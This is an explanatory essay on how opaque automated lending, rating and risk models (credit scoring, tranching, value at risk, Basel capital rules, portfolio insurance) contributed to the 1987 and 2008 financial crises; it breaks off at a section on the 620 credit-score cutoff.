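# The opacity of automated financial systems before and after the 2008 crash, and its lessons for the oversight of AI

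## What was automated in finance, and what makes a system opaque

From the 1990s onward, banks, mortgage lenders, credit rating agencies and investment funds handed a growing share of their judgements to statistical models and computer programs. Lenders used programs to approve borrowers, rating agencies used models to grade the securities built from the loans, and banks used other models to estimate how much they could lose. Between 2007 and 2009, many of the people in charge of these systems found that they did not know what risks had built up in them. A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot tell what it is doing, why, or what it will do next.

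The automated systems at the centre of the 2008 crash scored loans, rated securities and measured risk. Trading algorithms, the programs that buy and sell without a person approving each order, did not cause the crash. They also failed, mainly in August 2007 and from 2010 on, but in other ways and with far less damage to the wider economy.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that Congress charged with explaining the crisis, concluded in 2011 that it was the work of people, "not of Mother Nature or computer models gone haywire". This was the view of the Democratic majority; the Republican members published two dissents, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*. The majority also found that firms and rating agencies had trusted mathematical models to predict risk, "replacing judgment in too many instances". These findings are compatible,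 because a model can run exactly as its builders intended while the people who rely on it misread what its output covers.

### The crisis in outline

US home values rose by 127 percent between 1997 and 2006, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Part of the credit behind that rise went to subprime borrowers, who had missed payments, a recent bankruptcy or a low credit score. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, put new subprime lending at $190 billion in 2001 and $625 billion in 2005. Lenders also kept a smaller share of these loans. Securities backed by them equaled 46 percent of new subprime lending in 2001 and about 75 percent in 2006.

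Then prices began to fall. Dozens of specialist subprime lenders failed in the first half of 2007, and in June hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed because of losses on their mortgage holdings. Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, helped JPMorgan Chase buy it. In September 2008 the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant companies that bought and guaranteed home loans. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, went bankrupt the same month, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with an emergency loan of $85 billion. Congress then agreed to spend up to $700 billion on troubled institutions, as the textbook publisher Lumen Learning recounts.

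*The Great Recession* (Rich, 2013) reports that house prices fell by about 30 percent from mid-2006 to mid-2009, and the S&P 500 share index by 57 percent from its peak. It also reports that US output shrank by 4.3 percent, unemployment reached 10 percent, and the net worth of households and nonprofit organisations dropped from about $69 trillion to $55 trillion. By the time the Commission reported, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

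Leverage, which means investing with borrowed money, made the fall in house prices so destructive to banks. A firm that owns $40 of assets and has borrowed $39 of that has $1 of its own, and a 2.5 percent fall in the value of its assets wipes out that dollar. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that, by one measure, the big US investment banks had leverage as high as this just before the crisis, and that they had to renew much of their borrowing every day.

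### One mortgage, from application to investor

Ashcraft and Schuermann trace a pool of 3,949 subprime loans, worth $881 million, that the California lender New Century Financial made in the second quarter of 2006. One example is a $225,000 loan, close to the pool's average, on the terms that covered about half of the pool by value. Its interest rate stays at roughly 8.3 percent for two years and then follows a market rate plus a fixed margin. The monthly payment starts at $1,566. Even if market rates don't change, the payment is 32 percent higher by month 31, and a borrower who started by spending 40 percent of gross income on the mortgage now spends almost 53 percent. Lenders probably made such loans expecting the borrower to refinance before the payment rose.

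The application went through FastQual, New Century's internet-based system for submitting and pre-approving loans. This was the first step at which a program replaced a person, the underwriter who used to read the applicant's credit file and proof of income and form a judgment. The program used the loan's terms and a credit score, a number that a formula computes from a person's borrowing record. New Century advertised a decision in under 12 seconds, as Inside Mortgage Finance reported in *New Century Trims Loan Approval Time With FastQual*. The score could also determine the interest rate, a practice that the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes as risk-based pricing. Nicolas Retsinas, a Harvard housing specialist quoted in *Housing* on the blog Calculated Risk (2007), thought that the score had come to obscure more basic questions, such as whether the income existed.

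A subsidiary of the investment bank Goldman Sachs bought the loans. A buyer at this stage is supposed to check the lender and its loans, and buyers were starting to automate this work too. Lehman Brothers, for example, arranged to use automated underwriting software on loans it was buying for its own pools, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Lehman to Use ARC AU to Buy Subprime, Alt A*.

Goldman's subsidiary sold the loans to a trust, a legal entity whose only business was to own them. The trust raised the money to buy them by selling tranches. A tranche is a slice of a pool of loans or bonds, ranked by the order in which it bears losses. The table groups the tranches of the New Century pool, using figures from Ashcraft and Schuermann.

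| Tranches | Share of pool | Rating | Interest above the market rate | Pool losses that reach them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior (five) | 79.35% | AAA | 0.07 to 0.24 points | Above 20.65% |
| Middle (nine) | 17.55% | AA+ to BBB- | 0.30 to 2.05 points | Above 3.10% |
| Junior (two) | 1.70% | BB+ and BB | 2.50 points | Above 1.40% |
| Bottom (one) | 1.40% | None | Whatever interest is left over | From the start |

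Borrowers paid more interest than the trust owed to its investors, and this surplus absorbed losses before any tranche did. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated the tranches using models that estimated the pool's likely losses and the protection each tranche needed for its grade. This was a second large transfer of judgement, because analysts rating an ordinary company's bonds relied mostly on their own assessment of the firm, whereas ratings of pools relied heavily on quantitative models. Almost four fifths of the pool therefore carried the highest possible rating, although its borrowers had an average credit score of 626, well inside the subprime range.

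The middle tranches often went into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a security that pools bonds or loans and sells new tranches of the pool. Because the new tranches ranked investors afresh, much of a pool of BBB tranches could be rated AAA, on the assumption that the underlying mortgage pools would not all go bad together. Rating agencies used models to estimate how likely that was. A CDO-squared, which pools the tranches of other CDOs, relied on the same kind of assumption twice.

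An investor could also insure a tranche, or bet against one, with a credit default swap (CDS), a contract in which one party pays a fee and the other pays out if a named borrower or security defaults. Insuring $10 million of AAA subprime tranches cost $9,000 a year through the contracts that dealers launched in January 2007, and $76,000 a year through the next set, in July. Each party is the other's counterparty, and the protection is worth no more than the seller's ability to pay. AIG sold this protection on a vast scale, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the company's senior managers did not know the terms or the risks of what it had sold.

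The final investor in the chain might be a pension fund. It hired an asset manager, told the manager which ratings were acceptable, and compared the results with those of other managers. A letter grade, produced largely by a model, replaced reading about the loans. Mortgage tranches paid more than company bonds with the same grade, so a manager who refused them fell behind. In Ashcraft and Schuermann's account, the managers who followed the first buyers probably did less checking. This gave the arrangers of the pools less reason to check the lenders, until the rating agencies' opinion was the last constraint on lending standards. The two economists inferred this sequence from incentives more than they measured it, but it explains how several separate human checks could lapse at about the same time.

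### What an inspector can read

The programs and models along this chain differed in how much an outsider could learn by inspecting them. A written rule is the easiest to inspect. Under guidance that US regulators issued in 2001, signs of a subprime borrower include two payments at least 30 days late in the past year, or a bankruptcy in the past five. Anyone can apply these tests by hand and dispute the five-year cutoff.

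With a fitted statistical formula, a person chooses the inputs and the general form, and past data supply the numbers. Analysts at the bank UBS published one in June 2007 for estimating how many loans in a pool would soon default:

Coming defaults = 0.7 × (loans 60 days late + loans 90 days late + borrowers in bankruptcy) + loans in foreclosure + homes already repossessed

For the New Century pool in August 2007, this is 0.7 × (3.39 + 1.70 + 0.90) + 7.60 + 3.66, or 15.45 percent of the remaining loans. Adjusting for loans already paid off, the pool's young age, and a loss of 37 percent on each default gives a lifetime loss of 8.58 percent of the pool.

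An inspector can check all of this arithmetic by hand, but the weakness lies in the source of the constants. UBS took them from the record of earlier loans, and its method left out what would happen once payments jumped and borrowers could not refinance. In October 2007 UBS analysts allowed for that and assumed a larger loss on each default. Ashcraft and Schuermann calculate that these changes together roughly double the projected loss, from 8.58 percent to 17.16 percent. On the pool's full list of tranches, ignoring surplus interest, losses of 8.58 percent stop at a tranche rated A, while losses of 17.16 percent reach into one rated AA+. An inspector could not have found the weakness from the arithmetic alone and had to ask which years and which borrowers the constants were based on.

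Training a learned model, usually a neural network, adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the output fits the data, and nobody decides what each number stands for. An inspector can learn very little by reading the numbers, and so has to test the model on many cases or use research tools that recover parts of its workings. Learned models, and the AI agents built on them, reached the core of finance only later. The mortgage chain ran almost entirely on written rules and fitted formulas, so much of the opacity of 2007 arose in systems whose parts a competent person could have read.

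### Four sources of opacity

In a 2016 article on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, and the difficulty of following a learned model's workings even with training and full access. Burrell's examples were single programs, such as spam filters. For a financial system, it makes sense to combine the last two sources as technical difficulty, and to add missing or scattered data and the interaction of systems.

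The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, firms hid part of their borrowing before the crisis by using derivatives (contracts, such as the CDS, whose value depends on some other asset), by placing it in separate legal entities off their balance sheets, and by making their accounts look better before publishing them. Somebody in each firm knew the true figure, so disclosure rules can in principle deal with this kind of opacity.

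They do much less about technical difficulty. The rating agencies published their criteria for subprime securities, but investors still could not judge whether the models were any good. The volume of documents had a similar effect, even if every page was public. In the speech *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009), the Bank of England's head of financial stability, estimated that a diligent investor would have to read around 200 pages for an ordinary mortgage security and more than a billion for a CDO-squared (the Columbia Journalism Review reprinted the passage).

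A system can be opaque because nobody has the relevant information, or because it is scattered among too many parties. A "silent second" is a second mortgage on a home that the first lender does not know about. Among subprime loans in securities, the share with one rose from 0.5 percent in 1999 to 27.5 percent in 2006. A program that calculated the borrower's stake in the home without the second loan overstated it, even though the arithmetic was correct. Scattered data caused trouble on a larger scale at Lehman Brothers, which had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. A month before the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out who stood to lose how much on those contracts if Lehman failed.

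Interaction is harder to picture, because each owner may understand its own system perfectly well. Rating agencies fitted their models to past loans, in which careless lending was only weakly linked to losses. A lender who knew the published criteria could therefore relax its standards with little effect on the rating, and sell the loans for nearly the same price. As lenders did this, new loans came to differ from the ones used to fit the models, and the estimates became wrong even though nobody had changed the models. The lender's approval program and the rating model each worked as designed, so an examiner who tested them separately on the old data could have passed both.

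### Knowing, foreseeing and intervening

Opacity matters because it undermines control, which is the ability to know a system's state, foresee its behaviour, and stop or correct it in time. People can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. Top managers at the investment bank Merrill Lynch did not know how much the firm held in supposedly super-safe mortgage securities, and were surprised when they found out late. Officials in Washington were at least debating a housing bubble, but they did not foresee how far the trouble would spread. In the summer of 2007, both the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, assured the public that the subprime trouble would stay contained.

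The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators had ample power to intervene in many areas and chose not to use it, and that the Federal Reserve in particular could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending. Opacity does not excuse that, since reports of abusive lending were widespread and people could understand them without a model.

Investors further down the chain had weaker tools. In the New Century pool, the main remedy for a bad loan was the lender's promise to buy back any loan that broke its guarantees. That promise depended on the lender's ability to pay, and New Century filed for bankruptcy on 2 April 2007. By August it had bought back one loan out of 3,949, with a balance of $184,956.

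## Banks and regulators adopt statistical risk models, 1987 to 2006

In the late 1980s, large banks traded bonds, currencies, shares and derivatives on many separate desks, and their managers had no common unit for adding up possible losses. Statistical models provided one, and regulators came to trust these models enough to let banks use them to calculate how much capital they needed. An earlier attempt to limit losses by formula had gone badly wrong in the stock market crash of October 1987.

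### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

Portfolio insurance let a pension fund stay in a rising stock market while limiting its losses if prices fell. The idea came from put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price. Instead of buying puts, the fund followed a computer model that set the proportions of stock and cash for every level of the market, so that it sold as prices fell and bought as they rose. This was supposed to cost less than buying the option, according to a member of the official inquiry's staff in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole stock index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares.

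Portfolio insurance made sense for a single fund, whose sales were too small to move the market. But the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, found that the strategy covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares by October 1987, after growing more than fourfold that year. The strategy had also encouraged pension funds to hold more stock, because their managers expected to be able to sell quickly.

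The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, after poor trade figures and a tax bill that threatened corporate takeovers. Under a typical model, an insurer would sell more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall in the market. The market had fallen that far by Friday evening, which required at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that it should sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that more sales were coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

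On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of stock, which was over 40 percent of futures trading by anyone other than market makers. Three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. Each fall in price increased the sales their formulas required, and even Monday's selling was a small fraction of that amount. Arbitrageurs, who profit by buying the cheaper of two matching assets and selling the more expensive one, bought futures in Chicago and sold shares in New York, so the insurers' futures sales also pushed down share prices. After about 2 p.m., many arbitrageurs stopped trading because of delays in the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system, and the gap between futures and share prices widened.

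The Task Force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each fund had assumed it would find buyers when it needed to sell, without allowing for the other funds that would be selling at the same time. Only 3 percent of US shares changed hands during the decline, yet the market lost about $1 trillion. At 12:15 p.m. on Tuesday the main futures exchange in Chicago suspended trading, which shut out most portfolio insurers. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened. This sequence fits the Task Force's account well, though it is one episode on a chaotic day. The Task Force recommended, among other measures, circuit breakers that automatically halt trading after a large price move.

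The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), disagreed, arguing that this "cascade" theory relied on assumptions that might not match how people actually traded. It said the theory described, at most, a brief technical adjustment that brought futures and share prices back into line, and that this adjustment resulted from a general fall in investors' valuations of stocks rather than causing it. Trading in London lends some support to this view, since shares there were down 10 percent by midday on Monday, before New York had opened. Portfolio insurers did not start the decline, and nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without them. There is stronger evidence that they made the fall faster and more disorderly.

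### How value at risk works

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days, such as 1 percent. Dennis Weatherstone, who became chairman of J.P. Morgan in 1989, asked for a daily report on the risks of the whole firm. In October 1994 the bank published its method, RiskMetrics, as a fifty-page document with free data on the volatility of about twenty markets and the correlations between them. There was little standardisation in measuring financial risk at the time, and according to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) the model became the benchmark.

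The simplest version takes four steps:

1. Find the current market value of the portfolio.
2. Choose a window of past days and calculate the portfolio's daily volatility, which is the standard deviation of its daily percentage gains and losses.
3. Choose how rare a loss to measure. If gains and losses follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations occurs on 1 percent of days.
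4. Multiply the three numbers.

VaR (99%, one day) = portfolio value × daily volatility × 2.33

For a $100 million portfolio with a daily volatility of 1 percent, the one-day value at risk at 99 percent confidence is $100 million × 0.01 × 2.33, or $2.33 million. The bank should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two to three days a year.

The second step involves more judgement than the formula shows, because someone must choose how much past data to use. Suppose that daily volatility was 1.5 percent in the year before last and 0.5 percent last year. On the same $100 million portfolio, a one-year window gives a VaR of about $1.2 million and a two-year window gives $2.6 million, and both are correct. RiskMetrics gave recent days more weight, so its estimates reacted quickly to market changes, but past turmoil soon had little effect on them.

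Correlations between holdings matter just as much. If the portfolio consists of two $50 million holdings, each with a volatility of 1 percent, VaR is $2.33 million when they move in step but $1.65 million when they move independently, because gains on one then often offset losses on the other. A bank that estimates the correlation from a calm period, when the holdings move independently, will understate its risk by almost 30 percent if a crisis makes them fall together.

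Still, VaR was an advance for a bank's managers. It let them compare the risk of a bond desk with that of a currency desk, give each a limit in dollars, and check the next day whether the loss had stayed within the estimate.

### When many desks follow the same limit

Suppose the desk with the $100 million portfolio has a VaR limit of $2.5 million. At a volatility of 1 percent, its VaR is $2.33 million, which is within the limit. If volatility doubles to 2 percent, its VaR rises to $4.66 million, even though the desk has not bought anything. The largest position that now fits the limit is $2.5 million ÷ (0.02 × 2.33), or about $53.6 million, so the desk must sell about 46 percent of its holdings.

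One desk can usually do this without moving the price. But if twenty desks have the same holdings, the same limit and similar models, together they must sell about $930 million. They are selling because the market is already turbulent, which is when buyers are scarce. If their sales push the price down 5 percent, and this drop raises measured volatility from 2 to 2.5 percent, each desk's remaining position is worth about $51 million but the limit allows only $42.9 million. Each desk then has to sell roughly $8 million more, which can lower the price again.

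Selling is self-reinforcing when it lowers prices and thereby forces or triggers more selling. Portfolio insurance produced this effect by requiring sales when prices fell, and a value-at-risk (VaR) limit can produce it when rising volatility pushes a firm over the limit. The selling stops when measured volatility settles or when buyers without such limits step in. How far it goes depends on how many firms follow similar rules, which a trading desk can't learn from its own VaR report.

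### Banks' own models set their capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision (now spelled Basel), a group of supervisors and central banks from the main industrial countries, agreed minimum levels of capital in 1988. In 1993 it proposed a standard formula for the risk of trading losses, and banks asked to use their own models instead. The committee agreed, and its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the terms, which national supervisors had to apply by the end of 1997.

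A bank that chose this route had to calculate VaR every day at the 99 percent level, using at least one year of data and assuming it would hold its positions for ten trading days. Its capital had to cover the previous day's VaR or three times the average VaR over the last sixty days, whichever was higher. A bank could estimate ten-day VaR by multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of ten, about 3.16. For the $100 million portfolio, this gives a ten-day VaR of $7.4 million and a capital requirement of about $22 million.

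Some banks objected that their models were precise and needed no multiplier. The Basle Committee replied that extreme price moves are more common than the normal distribution implies, and that volatility and correlations can change abruptly. It added that the models usually measured positions at the end of the day and missed trading during it, that they could not adequately capture exceptional events, and that many valued complex instruments by simplified methods. The Committee also recognised that a short data window could give a very low risk figure after a long calm, while a long window would be slow to register a change. It chose the multiplier of three to allow for these flaws.

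They also required a backtest, which compares each day's estimate with the profit or loss that followed. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) tells supervisors to count the days in the last 250 on which the loss exceeded VaR. An accurate 99 percent model should average 2.5 such days, called exceptions. The table shows the Committee's three zones and the probability, derived from its figures, that an accurate model and one that covers only 97 percent of days would fall in each.

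| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier of 3 | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for a 97% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | Nothing | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | Under 0.1% | 22.1% |

If results are normally distributed, a model that covers 97 percent of days produces a VaR about a fifth too low, yet it would stay out of the red zone in 78 percent of years. A bank in the yellow zone could argue that it had been unlucky, but the burden of proof was on the bank. A stricter cutoff would have caught more bad models but also rejected more good ones, and 250 observations are too few to avoid this trade-off. The Basel rules that the Bank for International Settlements publishes today keep the same cutoffs, with the yellow zone renamed amber.

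A backtest checks a model against the recent past, so a model that would fail badly in a crisis can have a perfect record after a calm year. A loss just above VaR and a loss ten times as large each count as one exception, although the Committee told supervisors to consider the size of losses. The test also assumes that an exception on one day does not make another more likely, but turbulent days tend to cluster.

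### Long-Term Capital Management

In 1998 a crisis at Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) tested confidence in risk models. LTCM was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy clients and institutions. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who had won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. The fund looked for small gaps between the prices of similar securities and bet that they would close, as they usually had before. The profits on these gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to increase them. It began 1998 with about $4.8 billion of its own capital, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, and held assets worth more than 25 times that amount, so a 4 percent fall in their value could eliminate its capital.

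Russia defaulted on its debt in August, investors rushed into the safest assets, and many of the gaps widened at once. The fund lost more than 90 percent of its capital that year, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress. The Federal Reserve feared that a rapid sale of LTCM's positions, and of related positions at other firms, would endanger already unsettled markets. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a consortium of 14 banks had to intervene to keep the fund solvent, as the chairman of a U.S. House committee recalled at a hearing the next year.

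Officials drew a lesson mainly about borrowing. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) named excessive leverage as the main policy issue, because it makes one firm's trouble more likely to spread. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue*, the Working Group saw market discipline as the best defence. This meant relying on lenders and trading partners to restrain a fund that borrowed too much, although LTCM's own lenders and trading partners had just failed to do so.

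The auditors found that the securities and futures regulators had limited ability to identify the systemic risk that LTCM posed. According to *Long-Term Capital Management*, the Working Group asked Congress to let both regulators obtain information from unregistered affiliates of securities firms. The episode exposed a weakness in models and also a gap in data, since each lender knew its own dealings with the fund but no authority could see them all.

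### Basel II and the warning of 2001

The Basle Committee was by then preparing to use banks' models more widely. The 1988 accord put loans into a few broad classes, so a loan to a strong company needed as much capital as a loan to a weak one. A bank could therefore take more risk without holding more capital by lending to weaker companies. Hall, in *Basel II*, cites this arbitrage and progress in risk management as reasons for replacing the accord. The Committee published proposals in 1999 and 2001 and agreed Basel II in 2004. The new rules let a bank set the capital for a loan using either the borrower's grade from a credit rating agency or the bank's own estimate of the borrower's risk. Also in 2004, the SEC, the US securities regulator, opened a voluntary supervision programme that let the largest investment banks use their own models too.

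Seven academics, five of them at the London School of Economics, had answered the 2001 draft in detail. Their paper, *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001), argued that the rules could make crises worse. Its central objection was that VaR models treat market risk as if, like the weather, it were unaffected by forecasts. In practice, a forecast of high volatility leads traders to sell, and their sales create volatility. In calm times this hardly matters, because firms have different aims and their trades roughly cancel out. In a crisis, firms with similar models try to sell the same assets at once. The market then no longer behaves as it did in the data, so the most recent history becomes useless for estimating risk just when a bank needs the estimate.

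They gave two examples, the 1987 stock market crash and the dollar's fall against the yen in 1998. By 1998 many banks, funds and companies had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy dollar assets, expecting the dollar to rise. When the dollar weakened after Russia's default, these investors all tried to leave the trade at the same time, and the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days in October.

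Daníelsson and colleagues also described simulations of a market with cautious and bold investors. Without regulation, the bold investors buy when the cautious ones sell. A VaR rule stops them from taking on the extra risk, so prices fall further and recover more slowly, and in some cases the market collapses when it would otherwise have survived. This was the boldest claim in the response and the one with the least evidence. The collapse occurred only in simulations, and neither historical example involved a VaR rule imposed by regulators, though both showed that firms with similar strategies could make a fall in prices much worse.

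Other objections concerned the measure itself. VaR marks the threshold of the worst 1 percent of days but does not measure how large the losses beyond it could be. Two positions can each have a VaR of $1 million even if one can lose at most $1.1 million and the other can lose $100 million. A bank could legitimately exploit this by using options to move its risk into the unmeasured 1 percent. Sellers of protection on AAA mortgage tranches took a similar risk, earning a small, steady fee in exchange for bearing a rare but very large loss.

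VaR can make diversification appear to add risk, because the VaR of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose two loans each have a 0.7 percent chance of losing $10 million. Each has a 99 percent VaR of zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1 percent. If the loans are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.4 percent, so the VaR of the pair is $10 million. A bank that adds up the VaRs of its separate desks therefore can't be sure that the total is an upper limit on the VaR of the whole bank.

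In Daníelsson's tests, common methods gave estimates that differed by up to a factor of five. Daníelsson and colleagues wrote that the one-year minimum for data had become the maximum in practice, although windows of around ten years gave more precise forecasts. The square-root rule for ten-day losses holds only if returns are normal and volatility is constant, and neither was true. They also questioned the 99 percent level, because capital is meant to prevent the failure of the banking system, which is extremely rare, but regulators had tied it to a loss that occurs two or three times a year. In a column on the 2022 book *The Illusion of Control*, Daníelsson attributed much of this to a shortage of data. Almost every observation comes from an ordinary day, so an estimate of extreme losses depends partly on the modeler's assumptions.

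The critics also distrusted credit ratings, because agencies disagreed about the same company, reacted late to news, and were unregulated. Under the draft, a loan to an unrated company would require less capital than a loan to one rated below BB-, or at BB- itself, so weak companies had a reason to avoid being rated. The critics also expected the rules to amplify the business cycle. Measured risk is low in a boom, so banks would need little capital and lend too much. In a recession measured risk would rise, and banks would have to cut lending or sell assets when this would hurt the economy most. Supervisors had far fewer specialists than the banks whose models they were supposed to judge. Danielsson (2003) repeated the warning before the rules were final, arguing that Basel II might increase risk both in single banks and in the whole banking system.

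Defenders of the models argued that a flawed measure was better than none. When the Basle Committee adopted the backtest, it acknowledged that its framework was "limited and imperfect" but preferred it to judgement alone, or to a standard that gave banks no reason to improve their models. Even the critics accepted that the 2001 draft went a long way towards fixing the main defects of the 1988 accord. Without a risk measure, a supervisor could not have told a cautious trading desk from a reckless one. Supervisors who rely on discretion can also be lenient to their own country's banks, a danger the critics feared too.

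The multiplier of three is a good answer to complaints about accuracy, because it leaves a margin even if one bank's estimate is half what it should be. It does not answer the objection about banks acting together, and it may make that problem worse. When a bank's average VaR rises by $1 million, its capital requirement rises by $3 million, and if it cannot raise that money in a crisis, it has to sell assets. Daníelsson and colleagues wanted supervisors to have enough discretion to relax the rules at such moments, and noted that US law did not allow it.

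The dispute stayed largely academic until money markets seized up in 2007. *Basel II backlash*, an article by Wood in the trade magazine Risk, reported that critics were attacking the foundations of the accord for the first time since 2001. Wood quoted Charles Goodhart, among others, who had signed the response to the 2001 draft. Banks and supervisors had not yet fully implemented the new rules, so the models that governed trading capital as the crisis began were largely those of the 1996 amendment.

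## Automated lending and credit ratings, 1995 to 2007

A bank can check a value-at-risk estimate against the next day's prices. Mortgage lenders and rating agencies had to estimate the share of borrowers who would stop paying over several years, and they could not check their estimates until the loans had aged. They also had to judge how likely many borrowers were to default together. They used scoring models for single loans and a formula called the Gaussian copula for pools, and the estimates from both were far too low for the loans of 2005 to 2007.

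### Automated underwriting

In 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each released an automated underwriting system, called Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector respectively. A lender entered the applicant's income, debts and savings, the value of the home, and the terms of the loan. The program added the applicant's credit record, weighted these facts according to how earlier loans had performed, and either approved the loan or referred it to a human underwriter. Subprime lenders sold most of their loans to private investors rather than to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, but they built similar systems, such as New Century's FastQual.

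These systems relied heavily on the FICO score, a credit score from 300 to 850 calculated by the company Fair Isaac. The score does not include the borrower's income, job or home. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) reports that the average score in its sample of subprime loans rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006. The rising scores made borrowers look safer, but over the same years the share of loans with incomplete or no proof of income and assets rose from about 25 to about 45 percent.

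Bank examiners had little reason to look into the scores. Under a guide from the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, an examiner reviewing a lender that uses a generic credit score "does not need to obtain more information about the scoring system" (quoted in Bhide, 2017). A lender that built its own model could expect more questions, because inputs such as wealth and education may predict default well but also correlate with race, sex or age. The guide was meant to prevent discrimination, but it also made it easier for lenders to choose a score that left out income.

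### Lenders learn which facts count

Suppose two applicants each have a score of 600 and want to borrow 90 percent of the price of a home. One has a secure job, and the other works at a factory that is about to close. A lender that keeps its loans has good reason to find this out and turn the second applicant down. An investor who buys the loans sees only the score and the size of the loan relative to the home's price, and pays the same for both loans. A lender that plans to sell the loans therefore gains nothing by asking about the factory.

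Rajan and colleagues call information that a lender can document and pass on "hard" and the rest "soft". They argue that lenders stopped collecting soft information as they sold more of their loans. By their count, lenders turned about 30 percent of new subprime loans into securities in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006, somewhat above Ashcraft and Schuermann's figure for that year. Interest rates changed as this argument implies. In 1997 the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value) together explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates on new loans, and by 2006 they explained almost 50 percent. Borrowers with the same low score had once paid quite different rates, presumably because lenders knew different things about them, but those differences shrank.

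In their main test, Rajan and colleagues imitated a rating agency. They took loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold only about 35 percent of them, and fitted a standard statistical formula for the chance of default within two years. The formula used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan, any penalty for early repayment, and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They then applied it to loans made from 2001 to 2006 and compared its predictions with actual defaults.

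Defaults exceeded the prediction in every year, and the gap grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted, but the formula had predicted about 6 percent. The table shows the gap in percentage points for the next two years and the results of two attempts to close it.

| Loans made in | Formula fitted to 1997–2000 | Formula refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices added |
|---|---|---|---|
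| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting the formula each year with the newest loans removed a little over 40 percent of the error. For the last column, Rajan and colleagues also gave the formula the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. About half of the error left after refitting still remained. Falling prices cannot explain the errors on loans made in 2004 or earlier either, because a national index of house prices did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

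They also found that from 2003 on the errors were larger for loans with little documentation, where soft information matters most. When they fitted the formula to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s and used it to predict defaults on similar loans made in 1999 and 2000, before the boom in sales, the average error was close to zero. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), describes the problem as a case of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. A relationship found in past data may stop holding once it is used to set prices or rules, because that use can give people a reason to change their behaviour.

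Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that loan sales were the main cause. They tested the standard formula and a machine learning method, the random forest, on millions of US mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. Both could be very inaccurate on loans made outside the period used to fit them. This remained true after 2008, when private companies had almost stopped turning mortgages into securities. Kiefer and Mayock suggest a more general cause, which is that the relationship between the facts on an application and later events, such as a fall in house prices or income, changes over time. Fitting the models to a mix of good and bad years helped the standard formula but did little for the random forest.

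A default model can evidently fail for reasons other than loan sales. But changing economic conditions alone don't readily explain why rates for borrowers with the same score converged, or why the formula worked until sales took off. Most likely, both loan sales and economic conditions contributed to the errors before 2007, and falling house prices caused much of the error on the last and worst loans. Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent in November 2007, after the market for them had collapsed.

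### The dispute over the 620 score

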